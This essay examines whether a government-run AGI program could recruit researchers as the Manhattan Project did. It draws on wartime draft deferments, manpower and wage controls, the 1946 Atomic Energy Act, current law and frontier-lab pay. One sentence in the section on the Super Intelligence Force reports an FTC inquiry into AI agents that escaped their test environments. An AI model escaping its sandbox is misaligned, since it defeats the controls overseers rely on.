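# The Manhattan Project as a model for staffing a state AGI program: what carries over and what does not

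## The comparison and who makes it

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime program, with British and Canadian participation, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. People who want a government to lead the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often cite it as proof that a state can recruit the best scientists quickly. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions differ. These advocates propose a state AGI program, meaning any effort to build AGI that a government owns, directs or controls, whoever formally employs the staff. Whether a state could staff one today depends on why people joined the Manhattan Project and how many of those reasons still hold.

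### The wartime program and its workers

The bomb effort began slowly. In 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to look into the military uses of uranium. Roosevelt set up a small committee, which got little done. Optimistic calculations from Britain eventually changed minds in Washington, and the Army Corps of Engineers took over a much larger effort. Vannevar Bush, the scientist-administrator who won Roosevelt's approval for the expansion, guessed that it would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion.

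Most of that money went to factories. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, gives the breakdown in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*. Hanford and Oak Ridge, which made plutonium and enriched uranium, took around 80% of the spending, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, took 4%. At its peak the project employed nearly one in a thousand Americans, or roughly 130,000 people in a country of just under 140 million. The vast majority did not know what they were helping to make.

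Far more people than that worked on the project at some point. Estimates of the total usually run to half a million or more, so an average job had roughly four holders in about three years. Some of this turnover was construction crews finishing a plant and moving on, but many workers quit sites that were remote, crowded and uncomfortable. The project was constantly hiring builders and plant operators, partly to replace those who had left.

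The recruiting success that AI proposals aim to repeat mainly involved a small core of physicists, chemists, mathematicians and engineers at Los Alamos and at university laboratories such as Chicago's. Their nearest counterparts today work at frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models.

### Who invokes the precedent

The most official version of the proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress on trade and security relations with China. Its annual report of 19 November 2024 made 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The first asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The commission defined AGI as systems as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains.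 *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) reports that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a bolder claim a few months earlier. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, especially the chapter "IV. The Project", he mainly predicts a state AGI program and only secondarily recommends one. He argues that AI systems much smarter than people would decide military contests, that no startup can protect such systems from Chinese spies, and that Washington will therefore refuse to leave them to private companies. He expects some form of government project to start by 2027 or 2028.

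Aschenbrenner expects the government to neglect AI for years and then rush, as it did with the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments led to the first nuclear reactor, waited months for a $6,000 grant. American officials ignored a British report on the bomb for much of 1941 before launching a full-scale effort that December.

Aschenbrenner's program need not involve literal nationalization. He imagines something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the labs. The computing cluster would cost a trillion dollars, while the core research team would number "a few hundred researchers" and would move to a secure location. The Manhattan Project also combined enormous spending on plant with a tiny group of people who were hard to replace, so the comparison with Los Alamos is fair. But Aschenbrenner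 writes that the labs will "voluntarily" merge into this effort, and the quotation marks are his. Even if the companies did agree to merge, each researcher would still have to decide whether to go along.

The third prominent user of the analogy is Chris Wright, the U.S. Energy Secretary, whose department runs the national laboratories that grew out of the wartime sites. In February 2025 he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". He returned to the comparison that July, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, which describes the general idea as mobilizing public and private talent around AI infrastructure. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that officials have since used the comparison for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that applies AI to scientific research.

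The commission wanted Congress to create a program, Aschenbrenner predicted one, and Wright applied the Manhattan Project label to a race that private companies were already running. Only the first two uses imply that a state must recruit or take charge of the people who build frontier models.

### What the objectors say

Wellerstein's essay predates the AI proposals and does not discuss AI. He criticizes the habit of calling for a new Manhattan Project, which he found people doing almost every week, for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and even nutritional supplements. He searched a large collection of digitized books and found that the wording was rare during the Cold War and spread only after the Soviet Union fell. By then, he complains, it meant little more than "a big government investment".

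He argues that the phrase has to include secrecy to mean anything, because secrecy shaped everything else about the project. On this view, a public call for a new Manhattan Project is close to a contradiction in terms. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before Congress would ruin the secrecy, so the early money came from the president's discretionary funds, and officials scolded congressmen who tried to audit the project. Under this secrecy, the cost grew fivefold and the purpose changed. Fear of a German bomb started the work, but planners later turned to Japan, and a group of Chicago scientists tried and failed to reopen the question of the project's purpose. The secrecy also failed in its main aim, since Soviet spies penetrated the project deeply.

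Wellerstein allows one exception. A threat as grave as the fear of a Nazi atomic bomb might justify repeating the Manhattan Project, "warts and all". Aschenbrenner could accept that standard and reply that AGI meets it. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how large and how certain the threat is. This also matters for recruitment, because people accept hardship more readily to counter a danger they believe in.

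In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) observes that analysts have compared AI to at least fifty things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, and that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. She finds it useful in one respect, as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to single individuals, whether a president with sole authority over a nuclear launch or a chief executive who decides to release a model. However, a launch order kills directly, while a released model does its damage later, through the many people who misuse it. In her view, analysts have paid too little attention to some parts of the analogy, including the Manhattan Project framing. She wants to create "space and time" for the government to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is close to the opposite of what the commission wanted when it talked of racing.

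Other critics reject the idea of a single decisive weapon. An article in Lawfare, a national-security publication, argues that the Manhattan Project framing encourages a mistaken view of AGI as a "wonder weapon", and that AGI will be more like a general-purpose technology. This matters for hiring because a technology that is useful nearly everywhere has paying customers, so the people who build it can work for other employers. Nobody in 1943 could leave Los Alamos to build a rival bomb for a private company, because no such company existed and none would have had customers.

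Critics also point to a change in ownership. A South China Morning Post commentary on the Genesis Mission argued that Washington was the owner in the 1940s and is now only a tenant. The National Interest (2025) went further and claimed that China, rather than the United States, has applied the lessons of the bomb project to AI.

Most of these objections concern whether a state should run an AGI program or what kind of technology AGI is. Rejecting all of them would not show whether scientists would join.

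### Where American policy stands

As of early December 2026, the United States has no publicly known state AGI program of the kind the commission proposed. A secret one is conceivable, given the precedent, but it would have to hire or take over a few hundred researchers, whose employers and colleagues would notice. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since its window runs to 2028. So far the government has built mechanisms for coordination and enforcement.

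The main piece is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. (His administration now says "super intelligence" where others say AI.) He had earlier floated something more military: Graham (2026), in *Trump floats creating an ‘AI Force’*, reported in September that he had in mind an analogue of the Space Force, the service branch created in his first term. The body he actually announced has four leaders:

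- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring

They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

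The Force has no statutory authority and no budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with groups including companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organizations. According to Townhall (2026), it will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and failures, and it must report within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, on the technology's risks and opportunities and the federal role in overseeing it. Although Clayton talks like the commission ("The risk of not being first is high"), the Force has no money to pay researchers. Ferguson, another of its leaders, heads an agency that has opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that employ those researchers, over AI agents that escaped their test environments.

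The steps since October have not changed this. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) sets out its duties, which include organizing criminal and civil enforcement, keeping investigations from conflicting and acting as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force. None involves building a model. In December commentators were still debating what the Force is for. RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026) featured an article in which Frances Townsend, a former White House homeland security adviser, wrote of what the Force "has a chance to do".

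Congress looks unlikely to start a state AGI program in the near term, because its members are mostly drafting restraints on AI. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes plans for investigations of AI companies and for bills on incident reporting and audits. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes bipartisan interest in measures ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. Roosevelt could start the bomb project without asking Congress, but Aschenbrenner expects his version to need trillions of dollars in appropriations, which Congress would have to approve.

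### A test for joining and staying

A simple inequality helps to keep the reasons for joining apart. Economists use a version of it, the participation constraint, when they study contracts: a person joins only if the offer, all things counted, is at least as good as the best alternative. For a state program it reads

W + M − R ≥ A − P

W is the pay on offer. M is the value the person places on the mission and colleagues. R is the burden of secrecy and other restrictions on that person. A is the value of the person's best outside offer, counting both pay and the kind of work. P is the penalty for refusing, such as losing protection from the draft. All five have to be in the same unit, so it is easiest to think of each as an amount of money per year, even the parts that aren't money.

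Rearranging gives the lowest pay that will work, W = A + R − M − P. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has an outside offer worth 100, would give up 20 to avoid the restrictions and values the mission and colleagues at 30. If refusing carries no penalty, the state has to pay her at least 90. If refusing carries a penalty worth 60, it can hire her for 30. An observer who saw only that she joined for modest pay might credit patriotism or clever recruiters when the penalty was the larger reason. The basic risk in drawing lessons from the Manhattan Project is making the same mistake.

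M varies more from person to person than the other terms do, and it can be negative for someone who thinks nobody should build AGI or that this particular government shouldn't own it. Some researchers will therefore accept an offer that others refuse. M also rises for other candidates with each respected scientist who joins, so a program that recruits a few leading people early may fill quickly, while one that doesn't may never attract enough people at the same salary.

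The decision to stay is the same test, repeated as the terms change. Rival employers can raise A at any time. If a few good people leave, M falls for those who remain. When a war ends, P can vanish, along with much of M. The American nuclear program languished after 1945 until late in the decade, which Wellerstein blames on the lack of any coherent postwar policy. Judging by the inequality, another reason may be that peace had removed much of what kept the scientists there.

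Aschenbrenner's plan shows how the terms can work against each other. He expects researchers to face "extreme vetting", constant monitoring, work inside a sealed facility for classified material and "reduced freedom to leave". Restricting departures keeps people in by raising the penalty for leaving. But candidates who foresee this restriction will count it as part of R before signing, which makes them harder to recruit.

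Each wartime condition affected at least one of these terms. Total war and the draft raised P. Few rival employers and modest academic salaries kept A low, and lower still for refugee scientists with few places to go. An agreed enemy raised M. The task was bounded, so recruits could expect the isolation and secrecy to end with it, which made R easier to bear.

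## Total war, the draft and what a state can compel

During the war, the penalty for refusing (P in the participation inequality) was high for an American physicist of 25, who could be drafted into the Army if he turned down essential work. It was close to zero for one of 45, who could refuse and go on teaching. The draft therefore helped the project recruit junior staff, but its leaders had to win over senior scientists by other means.

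### How the draft held a young scientist

The Selective Training and Service Act became law on 16 September 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war. According to *Mobilizing Labor*, a chapter of an official history of wartime administration, the draft had registered 17 million men by the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor and almost 30 million a year later, when it covered ages 18 to 45. About 6,500 local boards chose who would serve.

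A man could stay out of uniform if his draft board granted him a deferment, an official postponement of service. His employer applied for it, explaining that his work was essential and that nobody else could readily do it. When the deferment ran out, the employer had to apply again. A man who quit the job lost his claim to deferment. A healthy 25-year-old who turned down war work in a laboratory therefore faced a real chance of combat.

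Radar and other military research could also earn him a deferment, so P was a penalty for staying out of war work rather than for turning down the bomb project. The Manhattan Project still had to compete for him with the laboratories doing that research.

Secrecy made deferment applications awkward to write. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Draft and the Bomb (1942)*, describes officials telling draft boards in cryptic terms that a young man was irreplaceable, and some boards suspecting draft dodging. One letter had to disclose that its subject was a "cyclotron engineer" at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. In September 1942 Norman Hilberry, an associate director there, proposed arguing that even junior assistants understood the nature of the work, so the enemy could learn a great deal by capturing one at the front. He had also tried to hire women with physics degrees, whom no board could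 draft, but found very few.

In Wellerstein's account, the problem seems to have gone away by October 1942, when General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, wrote a letter that basically authorized automatic deferments for work under his command. It came back a year later. The Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, compiled its own personnel history, which runs to the end of 1946 and mostly leaves out Los Alamos. The law left each case to a local board and, by late 1943, forbade deferring whole occupations or whole plants at once. Meanwhile the Army needed more men, and the rules tightened:

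| Date | Change in the draft rules |
|---|---|
| 1 October 1943 | Boards begin drafting men who were already fathers before Pearl Harbor |
| 11 December 1943 | Having dependents no longer earns a deferment |
| January 1944 | Men under 22 cannot get a job deferment unless the state's draft director makes an exception |
| May 1944 | The same restriction reaches men under 26 |
| 2 December 1944 | Boards may draft men who quit their jobs without permission, including men whom the Army had earlier found unfit |
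| 21 February 1945 | Men under 30 have to be "indispensable and irreplaceable" to the war program |

These changes threatened the project more than they threatened most employers, because its science was so new that only recent graduates and a few professors had any training in it. In late 1943, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, predicted disaster, according to *Scientists in uniform*, an article on the drafted staff there.

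Until December 1943, the Manhattan District kept a "hands-off" attitude to its contractors' draft troubles, apart from special cases such as 31 young scientists and technicians whom Groves backed himself. It then set up a review board of three Army officers. Over the next three years, the District approved 61,219 applications for deferment and sent them on to the draft authorities. These covered fewer men than applications, because 13,560 were renewals. In early 1944, the authorities made 566 exceptions for scientists under 22. The District recorded only one case of a contractor losing a draft-eligible man it needed, though this is the District's account of its own success.

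The District also used deferments to discipline workers. It refused to support a deferment for any man, however important, who was a "job jumper", an unauthorized striker, a conscientious objector or someone who was often late or absent. It even obtained deferments for 14,904 men whom the Army had already rejected or passed for limited duty only. These men hardly needed protection, but the District wanted to be able to take their deferments away if they quit or stayed home.

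A second way to keep scientists at work was to put them in uniform. On 22 May 1943 the Army created the Special Engineer Detachment, at first with 334 places. According to the Nuclear Museum, technical staff who were drafted could then be assigned straight back to the project. Recruiters also searched Army camps and university training programs for qualified men. According to a history from Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, soldiers made up 42 percent of the staff at Los Alamos at the peak. Not all of these soldiers were scientists.

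The Army did not have to persuade a drafted technician to join the project, since he went where it sent him. But its worst threat, sending him into combat, was weaker than it looked. Hilberry's worry about capture had become policy, and soldiers who left the project knowing its secrets could not go to Europe or to parts of the Pacific where the enemy might take them prisoner.

### Controls on changing jobs and raising pay

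The state relied on weaker controls for women and older men. The War Manpower Commission, which Roosevelt created in April 1942, began with local agreements among employers. The first covered Baltimore in August 1942, and most important industrial areas followed. Employers in essential industries promised not to hire a worker from another essential employer without a certificate of availability, which the old employer or the government's Employment Service could issue. On the Manhattan District's projects, a worker who left without a certificate was technically barred from other jobs for sixty days. In the inequality, the rule reduced A by making the best outside offer slower to take up.

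The rule did not reduce A by much. *Allocating Labor Supply*, a later chapter of the same official history, says it probably stopped few people who really wanted to move. Employers took part voluntarily, and a worker whose boss refused him a certificate could get himself fired or apply to the Employment Service. About 6 percent of workers quit in September 1943. Boeing's Seattle plant hired 250,000 people in the three years after June 1940 but employed only 39,000 at the end of them. These figures mainly describe factory workers, so they are weak evidence about physicists, but they show that the rule had little force of its own.

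The Manhattan Project gained more from using the same system to recruit people from other employers. Large chemical companies often released key staff when the District told them that the work was vital. If a company refused, the Commission could issue the statement of availability anyway. From June 1944 the project also held the highest priority for labor in the country. But a statement only allowed a man to leave his employer, and he could still decline to move to a desert town in Washington State.

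Wage controls limited what rival employers could offer a physicist. The 1942 Little Steel formula held most general raises to 15 percent above January 1941 levels, and that October Congress gave the president wider power to stabilize wages and salaries. Raises on the government's own projects also needed its approval, and Groves and the Under Secretary of War personally authorized the highest salaries.

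Senior scientists got past these limits. The Manhattan District thought many of their salary demands were excessive but met them because the project could not succeed without these scientists. University staff probably received the largest raises of anyone on its payrolls. Even with a draft, labor priorities and wage controls in force, the government still bargained with individual professors and sometimes lost.

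### Were the experts conscripted?

The government conscripted some of the scientists who built the bomb, but not those who led the work. The men in the Special Engineer Detachment were conscripts, and the same is partly true of young civilians who would otherwise have gone into the Army. The draft effectively stopped at 38, an age Oppenheimer reached in April 1942. Enrico Fermi was already 40, and Niels Bohr was 58 when he arrived in America at the end of 1943.

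The Army at first planned to commission the Los Alamos scientists as officers and run the place as a military laboratory. Oppenheimer was willing, but Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists he was trying to recruit from the radar laboratory at MIT, objected that military rank would interfere with scientific judgment. The government could not order them to New Mexico, so in February 1943 Groves agreed that the laboratory would begin as a civilian one, and it stayed civilian. Even then, Bacher took the job only on the understanding that he would resign the day the laboratory became military, and Rabi came only as an occasional adviser.

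The government had no power to assign civilians to jobs, and Congress refused to grant it. In 1943 Senator Warren Austin and Representative James Wadsworth introduced a national service bill that would have let the government assign men up to 65 and women up to 50 to war jobs. Britain already had such a law. Roosevelt endorsed the principle in January 1944 and again a year later, but unions and business groups opposed it, and the Austin–Wadsworth bill never came to a vote in either chamber. A narrower measure for men aged 18 to 45 passed the House in February 1945. The Senate voted down the final compromise on 3 April, five weeks before Germany surrendered.

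Timing helps explain why national service failed in Congress. *Allocating Labor Supply* points out that the idea got no serious hearing in 1941 and 1942 because labor was still plentiful, and by the time labor ran short, many people thought the worst of the war was over. A future Congress might be more frightened, but a plan that relies on ordering civilian researchers to work for the state assumes a power that Congress withheld in the largest war the country has fought.

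### What American law allows now

The United States has drafted nobody since 1973, and Congress would have to pass a new law before inductions could resume. Men aged 18 to 25 still have to register, including most immigrants but not men on temporary work visas, while women do not. The defense act signed in December 2025 requires the Selective Service System to register these men automatically from federal records, starting about a year later. This will make the list more complete, but it does not restore the power to call anyone up, and many of the researchers a state AGI program would want are older than 25.

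The draft continued to shape scientific careers after 1945. *‘The Danger Lies in the Future’* (Stone, 2026) examines the government's decision to defer college students when the need for scientific manpower was acute. Like the wartime deferments, this policy rewarded young men for choosing work the state wanted rather than ordering them into it.

Congress has also drafted people for a particular skill. In September 1950, to supply the armed forces with physicians for the Korean War, it passed a law to draft doctors, dentists and related specialists, who had to register up to the age of 50. The first to be called were those whom the government had trained or deferred as students during World War II and who had then served little or not at all. Many doctors volunteered for commissions before their turn came, so the number inducted understates how many people the threat of the draft recruited.

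A doctor named Orloff, drafted under this law, refused to say whether he had been a Communist, and the Army would not make him an officer. In *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953), the Supreme Court refused to order the Army to commission him or release him, though the government conceded that it had to give him medical duties. An AI researcher who failed a security check would be a harder case, because the state could draft him but could not let him work on the models.

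A modern version of the doctors' draft is the Health Care Personnel Delivery System, a standby plan to draft doctors, nurses and other medical workers, including women, if Congress and the president approve it by law. There is no equivalent for computer scientists. In early 2003 the acting head of Selective Service suggested to Pentagon officials that people up to 34 should report whether they had scarce skills such as computing or languages, but the proposal was not adopted. A draft of AI researchers is therefore conceivable, given the medical precedent, but the state would have to pass a law and compile a list of people with the relevant skills.

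The US government would be on firmer legal ground compelling researchers to work if it made them soldiers. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that military conscription does not violate it. The legality of compulsory civilian employment is more doubtful. In *Pollock v. Williams*, decided in April 1944, the Court struck down a Florida law that allowed the state to punish workers who took an advance on their wages and then did not do the work. The justices treated the right to change employers as a worker's main defense against bad treatment. The Court has never ruled on a national labor draft because Congress has never passed one. The most defensible approach would probably be to copy the Special Engineer Detachment by inducting people into the military first and then assigning them to a laboratory.

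Discussions of AI most often cite the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to put government contracts ahead of other work. Officials threatened to use it against Anthropic in the company's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. The act gives the president much less power over people. Its section on priority contracts covers "contracts or orders (other than contracts of employment)", so the president can demand priority access to a company's computers or models, but this does not stop its engineers from resigning. The act also lets him allocate "services". A lawyer might try to read that word broadly enough to cover individual workers, but no administration has used it to assign individuals to jobs.

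The government's most visible recent step toward putting technologists in uniform relied on volunteers. In June 2025 the Army created Detachment 201 and swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had earlier led research at OpenAI. They were to keep their civilian jobs and advise part-time, for about 120 hours a year. With four senior executives, the detachment works as a channel for advice. But reserve officers can be called up involuntarily in an emergency, so a much larger scheme of this kind could give the state some hold over people who had agreed to it in advance.

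### Making the state the only employer

A state that cannot order researchers to join might instead remove the jobs they would otherwise take. The government would then have a monopsony, as the only employer for frontier AI research. This reduces A without changing P.

The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of the country's fissionable material and, with small exceptions for research, of the plants that produced it. The act also ended private patents on atomic weapons and kept information about them secret by default. An American who wanted to design bombs or build reactors on an industrial scale had to work for the Commission or one of its contractors. In 1954 Congress loosened this by letting private companies own reactors under license.

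The proposed modern form of compulsion is control of computing power. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips in large data centers, which are hard to hide and have few owners. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Using it to secure enough computing power for a government project could in practice ban private frontier training, without the government buying any company. She adds that people disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

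The effect of closing private frontier work on pay depends on how much of an outside offer's value comes from the work itself. The hypothetical researcher in the earlier example had an outside offer worth 100, and the state had to pay her 90. Suppose that 40 of the 100 came from the chance to work on the most advanced models. If the state closes private frontier work, the value of her outside offer, A, falls to 60, and the state can hire her for 50. But she may also resent a government that shut down her employer. If that lowers M from 30 to −10, the state has to pay her 90 again.

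Much of A survives the closure. She could build products on existing models, work for a trading firm, design chips or return to a university. She could also go abroad, unless the state stopped that too. If her shares have already made her rich, she could stop working. Physicists in 1946 could also leave, and many went back to teaching. But the 1946 act closed a line of business that private companies had barely entered, whereas closing frontier AI today would end thousands of jobs and anger paying customers.

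A government that is the only employer of researchers is also tempted to hire too few of them. Suppose 300 researchers each earn 50 and the next good candidate will come only for 51. If everyone in the same grade must earn the same, the state has to pay the new researcher 51 and give the other 300 a raise of 1 each, so the hire costs 351. A budget office will be inclined to leave the post empty. This is the standard economic objection to monopsony, and it matters for a program that wants the best few hundred people it can find.

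Laboratories funded by the same government can still compete for staff. After the war and its manpower controls ended, the government's atomic laboratories began poaching staff from one another. In 1946 the Manhattan District's personnel staff considered uniform salaries and employment rules across the laboratories, partly to stop this, although uniformity would have gone against the policies of the universities and companies that ran them. A state AGI program that used OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as contractors would face the same choice between suppressing competition for staff and paying for it.

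A government may also stop well short of monopsony. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) predicts that Washington will start with reporting and testing rules, then require government permission for some training runs and releases, and then have classified work done inside companies that stay private. It would take over the labs outright only after a crisis or if those stages failed. Under this soft nationalization, meaning growing control through many separate measures, the labs still compete for researchers. A stays high, and the added oversight raises R.

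### Whether compelled researchers would do good work

Even a state with unlimited legal power might get poor results from using it. The fullest argument for this is *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), a thought experiment by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab. jhallard invents the events and assumes, for the sake of argument, that a sufficiently motivated government can change any law in its way.

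In the story, the government first forces Anthropic to let it use an existing model without the usual contractual limits. Within months that model is out of date. The government then gets the newest model, finds that it has been trained to refuse certain military and surveillance tasks, and compels the company to produce a version without those refusals. Taking what the staff have already made is no longer enough, because the government now needs them to make something new.

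They make it, but take twice as long as usual. People stop working late and write cautious memos to cover themselves. Over a month, three or four senior researchers leave, probably starting with the alignment specialists, whose work the order affected most. Their colleagues have to take over complicated systems that only those who left understood. Investors grow nervous, the company struggles to pay for the computing it has ordered, and the government rescues it in exchange for board seats and more classified work. Clearance rules then divide the staff, and customers and researchers gradually leave for competitors. By then the lab has fallen behind, and the government controls it.

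jhallard's underlying claim is that the state can replace a chief executive but "can't force a researcher to show up and sprint 80 hours a week". The participation condition misses this, because it only asks whether a person joins or stays. Someone can stay on the payroll and give much less, and an outside official would find it hard to tell a sullen researcher from one whose experiments aren't working. The Cairo Review makes a similar point about Beijing, which can compel its AI companies more easily than Washington can and might still ruin them by driving off their best engineers.

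The story is weak evidence. It depends on every step happening, from the first resignations to the loss of customers, and its author calls it intentionally simplified and one plausible path. Much of the damage also depends on rival labs being ready to hire the people who leave. A government that closed all private frontier work at once would remove those rivals, at least inside the United States, but it would not prevent the loss of effort.

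The Manhattan Project suggests that compelled people can work very hard. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in a 1975 lecture that the drafted young engineers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months without being told what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission for them to be told, they began working nights without being asked, improved the method and solved nine problems in three months. This is one man's account, given thirty years later, but if it is roughly right, the drafted engineers became much more productive because they believed in the purpose of their work. An AI researcher who understood the purpose and objected to it would presumably work less hard.

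The best objection to jhallard's argument is one he raises himself. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people can break under pressure, but one where 15 executives oversee mostly automated work starts to resemble an ordinary defense contractor, which governments know how to handle by replacing directors and threatening executives with personal liability. On this view, the researchers' bargaining power shrinks over time, and a patient government could wait. But nobody knows how fast it will shrink, and the last few dozen people, whose judgment nobody has managed to copy, might keep their leverage indefinitely. A government that thinks it is in a race may not be willing to wait.

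## Rival employers and pay

Companies had been hiring physicists for decades when the Manhattan Project began recruiting. But none was developing an atomic bomb to sell, so none had a reason to offer a nuclear physicist many times his university salary.

### The job market around 1940

Physics was a small profession. American universities awarded 148 physics doctorates in 1940, according to *Employment Outlook for Physicists* (Seltzer and Cain, 1953), a Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin. The American Physical Society had somewhat under 4,000 members. Most physicists taught at colleges and universities, but industrial laboratories were hiring quickly. They employed 797 physicists in 1938 and 1,423 in 1940, though part of the increase appeared only because the later survey reached more laboratories. If the profession numbered four or five thousand, a guess based on the society's membership,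 companies employed roughly a third of it.

Some of these companies did first-rate physics. Clinton Davisson of Bell Telephone Laboratories shared the Nobel Prize in 1937. Westinghouse built a large particle accelerator near Pittsburgh that year, and in 1940 physicists at General Electric helped separate tiny samples of uranium-235, the isotope used in the Hiroshima bomb.

Industry also paid more. Around 1940, a full professor at a public university made about $4,000 a year, and an instructor about half that. Good industry figures for that date are hard to find, but a government survey in early 1951 put the median physicist's income at $6,200 and the best-paid quarter at $8,000 or more. Seltzer and Cain show that physicists in that survey earned more in companies than elsewhere, whether they held a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree. Even so, colleges employed close to 60 percent of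 those with doctorates. Many physicists evidently preferred academic work, and the pay gap was small enough that they could afford to choose it.

The war reduced private demand for research. Companies cut their own spending on research from $560 million in 1942 to $410 million in 1943, while federal spending rose from $490 million to $780 million. Company laboratories were busier, but the government was paying for more of their work. After the war, private spending almost doubled, from $430 million in 1945 to $840 million in 1946. Physicists therefore had a better outside offer (A in the participation inequality) just as the penalty for refusing war work disappeared.

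Companies did much of the Manhattan Project's work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, while Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. DuPont, which did not want to look like a war profiteer, took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs.

Oppenheimer competed for recruits mainly with universities and other war laboratories. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists nine universities, the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and the National Bureau of Standards as sources of the first recruits, but no companies. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer reported in January 1943 that only one of the men he had approached, Bacher from the radar laboratory, had agreed to come.

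### Neither gain nor loss

The radar and bomb projects did not compete for scientists on pay. The government's wartime research office followed a rule that scientists should neither gain nor lose by war work, and the University of California, which ran Los Alamos under contract, applied it there. Professors kept their old monthly rate of pay. Universities generally paid for about ten months' work a year and Los Alamos required twelve, so a $4,000 salary became $4,800. This conversion may explain some of the large raises for university staff that the Manhattan District complained about. Men from industry also kept their old pay, so one of them could earn more than the professor who supervised him.

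The resulting salaries look modest and close together. Oppenheimer's salary as director is usually given as $10,000 a year, or roughly $190,000 in 2026 prices. Teachers at the Los Alamos school averaged $72.57 a week, or about $3,800 over a full year, so the director earned less than three times as much as the average teacher. Drafted technicians earned far less. An Army private's base pay was $50 a month, plus food and lodging, and even a sergeant earned a fraction of what a civilian scientist working next to him did.

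With pay fixed in this way, physicists chose between laboratories on other grounds, and recruiters had to bargain over those. *“Military laboratory” evolves into academic outpost* reports that when Bacher and Rabi objected to military rank, Oppenheimer became alarmed that he could not recruit the men he needed on such terms. The Army's decision to start with a civilian laboratory added nothing to salaries and probably helped recruiting more than a raise would have.

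### What frontier labs pay

As recently as 2011, most AI researchers worked in universities, and the market for them looked rather like the physicists' market. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, DeepMind was spending about $345,000 per employee when Google bought it in 2014, and top pay in the field reached about $500,000 by 2017 and passed $700,000 around 2023, after ChatGPT appeared.

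Pay figures for 2026 are incomplete because labs do not publish pay scales that include stock. Advertised base salaries for research staff run from roughly $300,000 to $700,000, and stock can be worth much more. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee, including employees who do no research. For an established researcher who is not famous, $2 million a year is a reasonable guess. The highest offers have reached $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year.

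The universities that supplied scientists to Los Alamos would be a poorer source of recruits today. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. A state AGI program would therefore have to recruit many of its best candidates from companies.

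Stock makes these people harder to hire than their salaries suggest. A lab typically grants shares that vest, becoming the employee's property in stages over several years, and anyone who leaves forfeits the rest. Suppose a researcher received a grant worth $2 million over four years, and the share price has since tripled. Her stock is now worth $1.5 million a year instead of the original $500,000, and a new employer has to match the larger figure.

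Expected stock listings add to this, because shares in a private company can be hard to sell. In August 2026 Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before either company went public. These researchers have a strong reason to stay until the listing. Once they can sell, some might consider a government job they would have refused a year earlier.

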